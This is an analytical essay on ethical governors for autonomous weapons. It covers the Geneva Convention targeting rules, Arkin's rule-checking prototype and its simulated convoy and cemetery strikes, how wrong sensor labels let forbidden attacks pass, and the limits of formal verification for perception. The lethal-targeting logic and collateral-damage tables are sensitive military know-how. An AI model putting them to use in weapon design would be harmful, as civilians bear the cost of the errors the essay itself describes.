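# Perception and situation classification in rule-based ethical governors for autonomous weapons

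## Background: the law of targeting and how a machine applies a rule

An ethical governor is a software component that sits between a weapon's controller and its actuators, the parts that aim and fire, and blocks any lethal action its written rules do not permit. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues published the best-known design in 2009, in the hope that a machine could apply the laws of war more dependably than soldiers do. The rules act on labels such as "combatant" or "hospital nearby", which come mostly from sensors and the software that classifies their data.

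Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, describes a hypothetical case in which the labels are known to be imperfect. Soldiers and five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, work in an enemy command centre in a city. The attacker can send in a small quadcopter with a gun. Its software recognises combat dress very reliably but is only moderately good at telling whether a person is holding a weapon, and it mistakes some mops and brooms for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that the drone will kill every soldier in the building and three to five of the civilians.

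Suppose the drone now has a governor with the rule "do not fire on civilians", and a cleaner comes down the corridor carrying a broom. If the software labels him a civilian, the rule stops the shot. If it mistakes the broom for a rifle and labels him a combatant, the rule does not apply, and the drone fires.

### The rules

The most important rules here come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in force since December 1978. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the conventions, publishes the text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The core rules still bind those states as customary law.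 The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) cites a customary rule beside the treaty article at nearly every step.

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the principle of distinction: the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. A governor could apply the same default, but it would help a civilian only if an earlier stage of the system had registered the doubt.

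Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit the attack's effects as the Protocol requires. Disproportionate attacks, which may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", also count as indiscriminate. The law therefore allows attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians, provided that the target is military and the expected harm is not excessive.

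Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

Article 41 protects soldiers who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. A soldier is hors de combat if the enemy holds him, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him unable to defend himself. He is protected only if he also refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone who "should be recognized" to be in that condition, so an attacker who failed to notice is not automatically excused. How much an attacker should notice depends on his circumstances.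 Wood contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before firing, with the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench, who has almost no way to tell whether a soldier is hors de combat. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, and the ICRC stresses that a soldier's status can change within seconds.

These rules require different kinds of information. To apply distinction, a machine must know what a particular person or object currently is. For proportionality, it needs a forecast of how many civilians will be near the target when the weapon detonates, and a judgement of the military value of destroying the target. For Article 57, it must know the available alternatives. A machine that applies all of these rules therefore needs far more information than the label "combatant" provides.

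Under the "Rendulic Rule", which grew out of a war crimes case after the Second World War, courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision. If a wrong label leads to the death of a civilian or someone else the law protects, there may therefore be no crime, provided the mistake was honest and reasonable.

How these articles apply to the cleaner is disputed. Wood argues that the commander may use the drone, and in this case must. The alternative is a precision-guided bomb that would kill everyone in the building and might damage the office block next door. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, so both weapons pass that test, and Article 57 then favours the one that kills fewer people. In his view, the commander is the attacker and the command centre is his target. He holds that the drone does not attack the cleaner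 in the legal sense, because it is not an agent and only executes a process.

The ICRC instead treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. The user must be sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. On this reading, a commander who expects the drone to shoot cleaners has launched attacks on cleaners. Wood's comparison with the bomb seems convincing about the number of deaths but less so about aim. Nobody aims a bomb at the cleaner, whereas the drone aims its gun at him because its software selected him.

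Both readings depend on how often the software gets the label wrong, which is unknown. The commander needs that error rate to forecast civilian deaths under Wood's reading, and to know whether he may activate the weapon at all under the ICRC's.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, after activation, can select and engage one or more targets with no further human intervention. Wood writes that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and many critics of the weapons use much the same definition. Such a weapon engages a target when its sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar echo, match a generalised "target profile" stored in the weapon. The person who activates it does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will set it off. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial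 intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated examples.

Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that most navies carry to shoot down incoming missiles, are an example that has been in service for decades. The system detects an approaching object, matches its movement to a threat profile and opens fire, while a human operator watches and can break off the engagement. Labels cause relatively little trouble here. Wood's claim that anti-missile systems engage objects that can only be hostile is nearly true for a missile in the last seconds before it reaches a ship, though it is too strong for air defence in general, where friendly and civilian aircraft share the sky.

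Until recently, most autonomous weapons worked under similar limits. The ICRC found in 2025 that militaries generally used them only against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians were present. It warned that the risk of error rises steeply when a target is military only because of how someone is using it. A weapon built to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could just as easily strike the same kind of truck carrying a fleeing family.

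A newer example comes from the war in Ukraine, where some drones complete the last stretch of their flight without a pilot, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link as they near their targets. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian regiment's analyst described drones on his own side that can finish an attack after the operator has lost contact. If the operator picked the target before the link failed, the weapon falls outside the ICRC's definition, which excludes merely "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen.

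*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with their operator. It adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles able to search for and choose targets themselves. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage of one such drone, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) records that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. These accounts come from one side of the war, but they describe autonomous weapons in use well outside the uncluttered settings of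 missile defence, in places where the weapon has to tell one kind of object from another.

### From sensor to action

A governor comes late in a chain of six links: sensor, classifier, label, assertion, rule, action. The cleaner's case shows what passes along it.

The drone's sensor, a camera, records an image of the corridor and sends it to a classifier, a program that assigns sensor data to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers today usually build classifiers by training them on large numbers of examples. Suppose this one has only two categories for people, "armed" and "unarmed", so it has to put a man with a broom in one of them. It outputs a label, such as "armed", and a confidence score, such as 0.87, which represents the certainty it assigns to that label.

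Next, the software compares the score with a threshold, the minimum certainty that the designers or commanders require for action. If they set it at 0.80, the label passes, and the software records "the target is a combatant" as an assertion, a statement in logical form that the rules treat as true. In ordinary true-or-false logic, the assertion includes neither the 0.87 nor the broom. The governor then checks its rules. In Arkin's design, these are prohibitions, which forbid lethal action under stated conditions, and obligations, which require it. The prohibition on firing at civilians does not apply. If the mission's orders require attacks on combatants in that building, the obligation does apply, and the weapon fires.

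Some labels don't come from a classifier. A hospital may be in the system because somebody entered its coordinates from a map, and if the hospital has since moved, the label is false. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile calls for, how reliably the software turns that information into a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. A governor's rule check does not improve any of these.

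A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question can wrongly answer yes or wrongly answer no, and which mistake is dangerous depends on the question.

| Classifier's answer | Truth | Question about the target: "Is this a lawful target?" | Question about the surroundings: "Is anything protected nearby?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rules allow an attack on a lawful target | The rules block or limit the attack, rightly |
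| Yes | No | False positive: the rules allow an attack on a protected person or object | The weapon holds back for no reason |
| No | Yes | A lawful target escapes | Missed protected object: the rules have nothing to act on, and the attack goes ahead |
| No | No | The weapon leaves a protected person or object alone | The attack goes ahead with nothing protected in the way |

A false positive is a protected person or object that the system labels a lawful target. A missed protected object is a protected person or object, such as a civilian or hospital, that the system fails to detect. Designers can reduce false positives by requiring more evidence before the system labels something a lawful target, but requiring more evidence before it registers a hospital would make it miss more hospitals. The confidence score alone does not determine what share of the people labelled as combatants are combatants,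 because that also depends on the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everyone the system observes.

### The claim and its tests

The claim at issue is that explicit rules are only as reliable as the labels they act on. This is close to a truism, since applying a rule cannot correct a wrong label. The substantive questions are how often the labels are wrong in war and how far a designer can write rules that do not depend on the doubtful ones.

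Accidents in which a system handled its inputs as its designers intended, and people died because those inputs were false, would support the claim. So would evidence that classifiers do much worse in battle than in testing, or that an enemy can easily change the label a classifier assigns by using paint, decoys or a stolen emblem. The claim would be stronger still if some of the law's categories had no outward sign that a sensor could detect. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who takes weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he steals for personal gain but loses it for as long as he is doing it to help the enemy, and the two thefts look the same to a camera.

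The claim would be false as a general statement about governors if rules that need only easy labels prevented most wrongful attacks even when the classifier was poor. One such rule limits where and for how long the weapon may operate. For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood proposes that a weapon should generally hold its fire until a person commits a violent act. Whether someone is firing a rifle is still a label, but an easier one than whether he belongs to an armed group. Missile defence may also count against the claim, because it suggests that for certain targets the labels are good enough for rules to work.

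Arkin concedes that people find it hard to tell in the fog of war whether a target is legitimate, and he expects that future robots may do better. If he is right, applying the rules correctly would still depend on how accurately the machine classifies targets, but its classifications could be more accurate than the ones soldiers rely on now.

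## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether to allow fire

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of their governor with funding from the US Army Research Office and described it in a 2009 report. They named it after the mechanical governor James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits. They call it a "bolt-on component" because it needs little interaction with the rest of the robot, and they want it to require a second opinion before any lethal action.

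The controller proposes an action, written ρ, such as releasing a bomb over a convoy. The report defines a set, P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, that contains every unethical lethal action, and the governor has to ensure that nothing the robot does belongs to it:

ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, for all ρ

When a proposed action belongs to the set, the governor replaces it with the null response, ∅, and the robot does not fire. The governor also notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and alerts the human operator. Nobody can list the set in advance, because dropping the same bomb may be lawful on one road and unlawful on the next, so the rest of the design is a procedure for testing proposed actions one at a time.

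### From sensor data to assertions

The robot's perceptual system must report each thing it detects as a pair (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is a confidence score. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ, for each class that matters. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of course slides on Arkin's book about the project, gives the formal rule that if λ is below τ, the robot produces the null response, ∅. Otherwise, the response can be any function the designer chooses.

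The same man with the same score can therefore be open to attack on one mission but not on another with a stricter τ. If the certainty is too low, the robot can still try to raise it, for example by moving to get a better look.

A module called the evidence generator combines the perceptual data with the proposed action, mission details such as the boundaries of the area where the robot may attack, and any outside intelligence. It produces a list of assertions, for example that the robot has properly discriminated the target, that the target is inside a designated kill zone, or that the target is near a medical facility. It posts these on the "evidence blackboard", a shared store that the rule-checking half of the governor reads. The generator recomputes the list each time the controller proposes an action, so if a target convoy has driven up to a hospital since the last proposal, the new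 list can include its proximity to the hospital.

The report does not specify how the governor should combine evidence from different sources. For example, the camera might label a truck as military with low certainty, while intelligence received over the military network identifies it as the enemy's. The governor is supposed to use both to update its judgement of the target, but the methods for doing so were "yet to be determined but likely probabilistic".

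### How the governor stores a rule

Arkin and his colleagues call each rule a constraint and store it as a record with seven fields. The example in the right-hand column is theirs.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short name for people to read | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
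| Full description | The law or order in words | The ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Classification | A group, such as discrimination or proportionality, that sets the order of checking | Not given in the example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

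The descriptions only let an operator read which rule blocked a shot and why. The governor decides using the logical form, which in this example differs from the law it represents. The law protects cultural property from attack, whereas the logical form forbids attacking any discriminated target near such property, even with a weapon that would not damage the building.

The governor keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. A short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. The rules of engagement can add prohibitions and are the only source of obligations.

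In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed a logic-based method for engineering ethically correct robots, and the 2009 report cites them for deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The prototype used the simpler propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that ordinary predicate logic is enough for war because the law and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They would save deontic logic for fields such as healthcare, which require deeper reasoning.

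### The algorithm

A component called the constraint marshaller fetches the active rules from both memories. The constraint interpreter, in the prototype a logic program written in Lisp, then matches them with the assertions on the blackboard. In plain words, the procedure is:

```
WHILE lethal force is authorised, military necessity exists
      and a person has accepted responsibility:

    IF the target is not sufficiently discriminated:
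        hold fire

    ELSE IF any prohibition is true:
        hold fire
        IF the target has surrendered or is wounded:
            treat as a noncombatant
            notify friendly forces to take a prisoner
        ELSE:
            report the reason and replan

    ELSE IF no obligation is true:
        hold fire and continue the mission

    ELSE:
        search for a weapon and a release position
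        IF the search finds an acceptable pair:
            fire
        ELSE:
            hold fire and continue the mission
```

The governor allows fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The design has no category for attacks that are permitted but not required, so the robot does not attack a convoy unless an order requires it, even where the law would allow the attack. How much restraint this adds depends on how broadly commanders write the obligations. One obligation in the prototype was "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

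If a check fails, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the actuators. In the prototype, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the planning software receives the name of the rule that blocked the shot.

The final test in the pseudocode, which checks whether the search found anything acceptable, follows the 2012 version. The 2009 pseudocode went straight from the search to the attack, although the accompanying text already covered the case where the search fails.

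### Choosing the weapon and where to release it

The search applies the "principle of double intention" from the philosopher Michael Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars*. Under the older principle of double effect, an attacker may accept civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, provided they are proportionate. Walzer adds that the attacker must also try to reduce them.

The governor's collateral damage estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks every release position from which that weapon would succeed and discards those that violate a prohibition, such as one whose blast would damage a hospital. For the rest, it estimates "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and the number of civilian, friendly and enemy casualties, and keeps the position with the least. If the carnage is too high for the importance of the target, the estimator tries a less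 effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

What counts as too high depends on the target's military necessity, a rating from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The values in the prototype were purely hypothetical:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

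As written, the procedure stops at the first weapon that passes and returns the least harmful release position for that weapon. It never compares the result with that of using a weaker weapon. This seems to fall short of Walzer's principle.

### Two simulated missions

The team tried the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software for robot missions, and the report describes two runs in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs flies a set path and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The military necessity is set to 2. To test the governor, the team made the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified.

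In the cemetery scenario, which the team modelled loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The evidence generator posts that the target is discriminated, is a muster, is in the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark, because the prototype counts a cemetery as one. The cultural prohibition is therefore true, and the lethality permitter blocks the attack. The system does not check whether some of the mourners might be civilians, because it has already labelled the whole group as enemy.

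In the convoy scenario, the aircraft finds enemy vehicles in the other kill zone, with a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi close by on three sides. This time no prohibition applies. The hospital rule forbids attacking a hospital, and the target here is the convoy. Soldiers near a cemetery are off limits because the cemetery rule also covers targets near the site.

The obligation to engage enemy convoys is true, so the system searches for a position from which to release a GBU-12. The estimator rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because that violates the law, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the target's military necessity is too low to justify that much harm. It finds a position that spares both buildings, and the system fires. No position would have avoided civilian casualties altogether, and the report treats the possible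 deaths of the people in the taxi as acceptable.

The governor allowed the bomb because the rating was 2. At a rating of 1, the table forbids any collateral damage, so the governor would have blocked the bomb even with the same sensor data and prohibitions.

The published procedure tests the GBU-12 bomb first and, if it passes, never considers the Hellfire missiles. In the report's illustrative figures, the bomb is 90% effective against a convoy of two to four vehicles and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire is 20% effective and can harm civilians up to 20 feet away. A commander might still prefer the bomb, since a missile that usually fails could mean several attacks on the same road, but the governor does not account for that either.

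These runs show that the software can apply several rules in the right order and find a release position that satisfies them. They do not test whether the labels are right, because in both scenarios the targets labeled as enemy really are enemy and the hospital is where the system has it recorded. The report gives no error rates for target discrimination.

### Civilian versions

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the design for the care of people with Parkinson's disease. Shim and Arkin explain in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* that patients gradually lose control of their muscles, including those of the face, which makes it harder for caregivers to read them. A small humanoid robot watches patient and caregiver together and steps in when their relationship goes beyond acceptable bounds. Arkin writes in a 2017 paper published by UNODA,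 the United Nations disarmament office, that the robot's rules come from occupational therapy manuals.

The project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes an evaluation in which the team showed people aged 60 or over videos of the robot's interventions and interviewed them about whether its responses were appropriate. This governor prompts actions instead of blocking them as the military one does, but it still depends on perception because the robot has to recognise that an exchange between two people is going badly.

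### The assumption and Sharkey's objection

In their 2009 report, Arkin and his colleagues call it a "major assumption" that robots can achieve "accurate target discrimination with associated uncertainty measures" in the fog of war. They present their architecture as a basis for acting ethically on that information "once produced". The 2012 paper repeats the assumption and adds that such discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Arkin and his colleagues nevertheless believed that machines would eventually exceed human performance, because they would have faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many more vantage points than a person could follow.

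In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argues for a ban on autonomous targeting by robots. He thinks Arkin's governor leaves out the hard part. He calls it a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from systems others have yet to develop. He says it has no direct access to the world through sensors and cannot itself distinguish between a combatant and a civilian, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He adds that it has no method for working out how the laws of war apply in a particular context or for resolving conflicts between them.

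Most of this accurately describes the prototype. Sharkey's claim that the governor has no inference engine seems too strong, since the Lisp interpreter does draw conclusions from rules and assertions, but it cannot do the common-sense reasoning about a battlefield that he has in mind.

Sharkey also objects on proportionality. He separates the easy problem of choosing and aiming a munition to limit harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all. Software for the easy problem might reduce the number of children killed in a strike near a school from two hundred to fifty, but it would not help anyone decide whether the strike is worth fifty children's lives. Arkin's estimator addresses the easy problem. The governor receives the answer to the hard problem from outside, as a rating from 1 to 5 and a table that people filled in beforehand.

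*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), which also calls for a ban, lists "ethical governor" among suspect names. The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned researchers against naming parts of a program after what they hope it does. He suggested using a name like "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that the program understood something. If a programmer renamed the governor's assertion TargetDiscriminated to G0034 throughout, the interpreter would give the same answers, because nothing in the rule-checking half of the governor depends on whether anyone has identified the target correctly.

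In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls his laboratory's work "baby-steps" and says it is far from a system anyone could field. He lists on-the-spot target discrimination and recognising who is hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. He expects robots eventually to follow the law better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the systems meet international standards.

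Sharkey and Arkin largely agree about what existed in 2013, but they disagree about whether machines will gain the missing perception. Sharkey expected limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and suspected that human-level discrimination, with the common sense it requires, may be computationally intractable. Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier. Arkin (2015) adds that if researchers declared the goal unattainable even in narrow battlefield situations, they would in effect be declaring artificial intelligence itself unattainable. That inference seems too quick, since a machine could do many other things well and still misjudge whether a man with his hands half raised is surrendering.

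Arkin's more practical reply is to limit such weapons to tasks like clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians. This makes the assumption about discrimination easier to satisfy. It also shifts much of the work of protecting civilians from the governor to the people who decide where to send the weapons.

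In the 2017 UNODA paper, Arkin still put battlefield use of ethical autonomy "a decade or two away". In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose scoring a weapon's legal and ethical readiness by simulating many variants of a mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. Among other things, they plan to record target sensing. Their worked example is the 2009 convoy, with its hospital, apartment building and taxi, and it begins after the aircraft has "encountered and discriminated" the enemy vehicles.

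## What correct rule checking guarantees when a label is wrong

A governor that applies every rule exactly as written is guaranteed to block every attack the rules forbid, provided that the assertions about the attack match the facts on every point the rules mention. The convoy example meets this condition because its labels are true.

We can treat the rule checker as a function R that takes a set of statements and returns "permit" or "forbid". Let A be the assertions on the blackboard and F the facts. The governor acts on R(A), but whether the rules forbid the attack depends on R(F). If A and F agree on everything the rules mention, R(A) and R(F) are the same.

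If they differ, the guarantee no longer applies. For any proposed attack:

P(forbidden attack) = P(R(A) = permit and R(F) = forbid)

If the rule checker works correctly, the chance of a forbidden attack is the chance that the rules permit an attack given the labels but forbid it given the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller proposes 1,000 attacks and the rules forbid 100 of them given the facts. If wrong labels lead the governor to permit 5 of those 100, the weapon carries out 5 forbidden attacks. Without a governor it would have carried out all 100, so the governor prevents 95. Proving that the rule checker has no bugs would not prevent the other 5.

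Many wrong labels don't change the rule checker's answer. If the classifier mistakes a tank for an armoured troop carrier, for example, the target is still military. "Forbidden" also means forbidden by the rules as written, which may differ from the law, as the cemetery rule does.

### Four versions of the convoy attack

Arkin's convoy scenario can show which labeling errors change the governor's decision. Suppose the commander has added a rule of engagement, worded like the cemetery rule, that forbids firing at any target near a medical facility. The order to engage enemy convoys remains in force, and in every case the estimated collateral damage is low enough to permit an attack.

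| What is on the road | What the blackboard holds | "Target near a medical facility" | "Enemy convoys must be engaged" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy convoy beside a hospital | Convoy, hospital | True | True | The governor blocks the attack, rightly |
| Enemy convoy beside a hospital | Convoy only | False | True | The governor allows a forbidden attack |
| Civilian buses, no hospital nearby | "Enemy convoy" | False | True | The governor allows an attack on civilians |
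| Enemy convoy, no hospital nearby | No identified target | False | False | The weapon holds fire and the convoy escapes |

The result for the missed hospital comes from reading the published algorithm, not from a simulation. The algorithm blocks an attack when a prohibition is true. It has no third value for "unknown", so a condition that nothing on the blackboard supports presumably counts as false. The evidence generator could instead post an explicit statement that no hospital is near, but it would rely on the same sensor data and maps. If those missed the hospital, the statement would be false and the attack would still go ahead. Designers could write rules that block an attack when information is missing, but the published rules do not.

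The missed hospital also defeats a second safeguard, because the damage estimator can't steer the bomb away from a hospital the system has no record of. In the report's illustrative figures, a GBU-12 damages buildings up to 500 feet away. The commander's extra rule and the estimator both depend on the same label, so they aren't independent layers of protection.

The wrong label on the buses makes the obligation true, so the governor treats the attack as required. The estimator would presumably also count the passengers as enemy casualties rather than collateral damage. An attack on a full bus on an empty road could therefore pass even at a military necessity of 1, where the table permits no collateral damage.

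When the system fails to identify the convoy, the missing label endangers no civilians, because the governor needs a positive identification before it attacks.

### Civilians missing from the damage estimate

The same fault can occur in the proportionality step even if the system has labelled the target correctly and no prohibition applies. Suppose "low" collateral damage means up to three civilian deaths and "medium" means four to twenty. The convoy's military necessity is 2, so the table allows low damage and forbids medium.

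The estimator compares two release positions. A bomb dropped from the first would endanger six civilians standing in the open. The sensors detect all six, so the estimator rates the damage as medium and rejects the position. A bomb dropped from the second would endanger fourteen civilians, two in the taxi and twelve under the roof of a bus shelter, where the sensors cannot detect them. The estimator counts only the two in the taxi, rates the damage as low and accepts the position, so the governor allows the attack that endangers more civilians.

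The estimator's search makes this kind of error more likely. It looks for the position with the least estimated harm, and an estimate can be low because few people are there or because the sensors missed them. If the counts are roughly right, the search will still usually reduce casualties, but it tends to select positions where the counts are too low.

### What formal verification proves

Engineers can go beyond simulation by using formal verification to prove that a program meets a written specification. In model checking, a common method, software examines every possible execution of a program, or of a model of it, and checks whether each one satisfies a logical property.

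*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies this to the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions. The usual safety property is □¬bad, which means that at every future moment, nothing bad happens. The paper replaces it with □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment, the agent *believes* that nothing bad happens. The agent's beliefs are the facts the program has stored, which may be incomplete or wrong, so they have the same role as the assertions in Arkin's governor.

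They made the change because proving the original property requires a model of the real world, and the assumptions in such a model are easy to overlook. Their checker instead gives the agent every possible combination of inputs and examines what the agent chooses. They write that the resulting guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues then applied the method to ethics in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They programmed an agent to fly an unmanned civilian aircraft and gave it a ranked list of things to avoid. They compare it to Arkin's governor, which would block every plan that breaks a rule, whereas their agent picks the least bad plan available. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway, and the agent turns left into the runway lights rather than right towards a member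 of the airport staff or straight on towards a manned aircraft crossing ahead.

For their proof they used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and does not take the expected evasive action. The checker explored every order in which the agent's plans might succeed or fail, a total of 54 states, and took 21 to 25 seconds to check each property. They proved that whenever the agent's plan violated one of its ethical concerns, every plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) extended the approach to a governor that predicts the outcome of each possible action before choosing one.

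*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) states that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026) summarises the work as proving that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy, but omits the qualification about beliefs.

In the brake scenario, the program contains a rule that all is well unless it has a stored belief that the brakes have failed. If the brake sensor stops working, the program doesn't store that belief and continues lining up for take-off with a manned aircraft crossing ahead, even though a proof about its choices would still be valid.

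Someone could probably verify Arkin's governor in the same way. Twenty true-or-false assertions have about a million combinations, and a computer could check them all to confirm that the governor never fires when a prohibition is true. The attack on the buses would pass this check, because firing is the correct output for the assertion "enemy convoy".

### Why a classifier cannot have the same proof

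To prove that a classifier labels civilians correctly, an engineer would need a specification such as "for every image that shows a civilian, the output is 'civilian'". The specification would have to define which grids of pixel values show a civilian, and nobody knows how to write that definition. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes the same problem for pedestrians and calls it impossible to specify such properties in a form that network-verification tools can analyse. *CAMUS* (2019) explains that anyone who could extract the number and location of pedestrians from an image without any mistake would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

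Breaking a concept into parts does not make it possible to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" in terms of legs, torso, arms and head, and points out that nobody can specify those either. "Civilian" is even harder to specify because it is a legal status that a person can have regardless of appearance.

Engineers can prove narrower properties of a network, for instance that no small change in brightness will alter its label for a particular image. If that label is wrong, the proof shows only that it will stay wrong under those small changes.

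Researchers have proposed substitutes for the missing definition, but each leaves open whether the labels are correct for real objects. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof. The simulator's settings determine where the pedestrians are, so the right answer is known, but the proof covers only simulated pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, and checking the first against it. It suggests that regulators could supply these reference networks, but someone would still have to establish that the networks were right.

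The problem is easier when a network estimates a quantity. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat a vehicle's position estimate as the true position plus an error. They put a statistical limit on the error and use it to calculate everywhere the vehicle could end up. Engineers can measure a car's true position, and a controller can tolerate being a few centimetres out, but no error between "civilian" and "combatant" is comparably small.

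As of June 2026, specifying perception was still an open problem. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call for new specification languages for computer vision. They expect the resulting guarantees to be probabilistic and to hold at least for data similar to the system's training data.

### A recent result for imperfect perception

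Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use measured error rates instead of a definition of the right answer. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network estimates from each image which of 15 positions the aircraft is in, and a "shield", which works much like a governor, removes unsafe actions.

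They first test the network on labelled images it was not trained on. From its errors they calculate how many positions it must list, instead of a single best guess, to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. This technique is called conformal prediction. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every position on the list.

They collected 5,500 images from a small simulated robot standing in for the aircraft and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps. Their shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. But sometimes no action was safe for every position listed, and the robot got stuck. At the 95% setting this was uncommon, and the robot completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and above, the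 lists were longer, the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs.

The 95% figure assumes that the images the robot sees in use are like those used for calibration. Scarbro and colleagues also assume that they can model the safety-relevant part of the robot's motion. Even under these assumptions, they have not proved that the shielded robot is safe overall, and they leave that proof to future work. They calibrated on images from random positions, but a shielded robot will visit some positions more than others.

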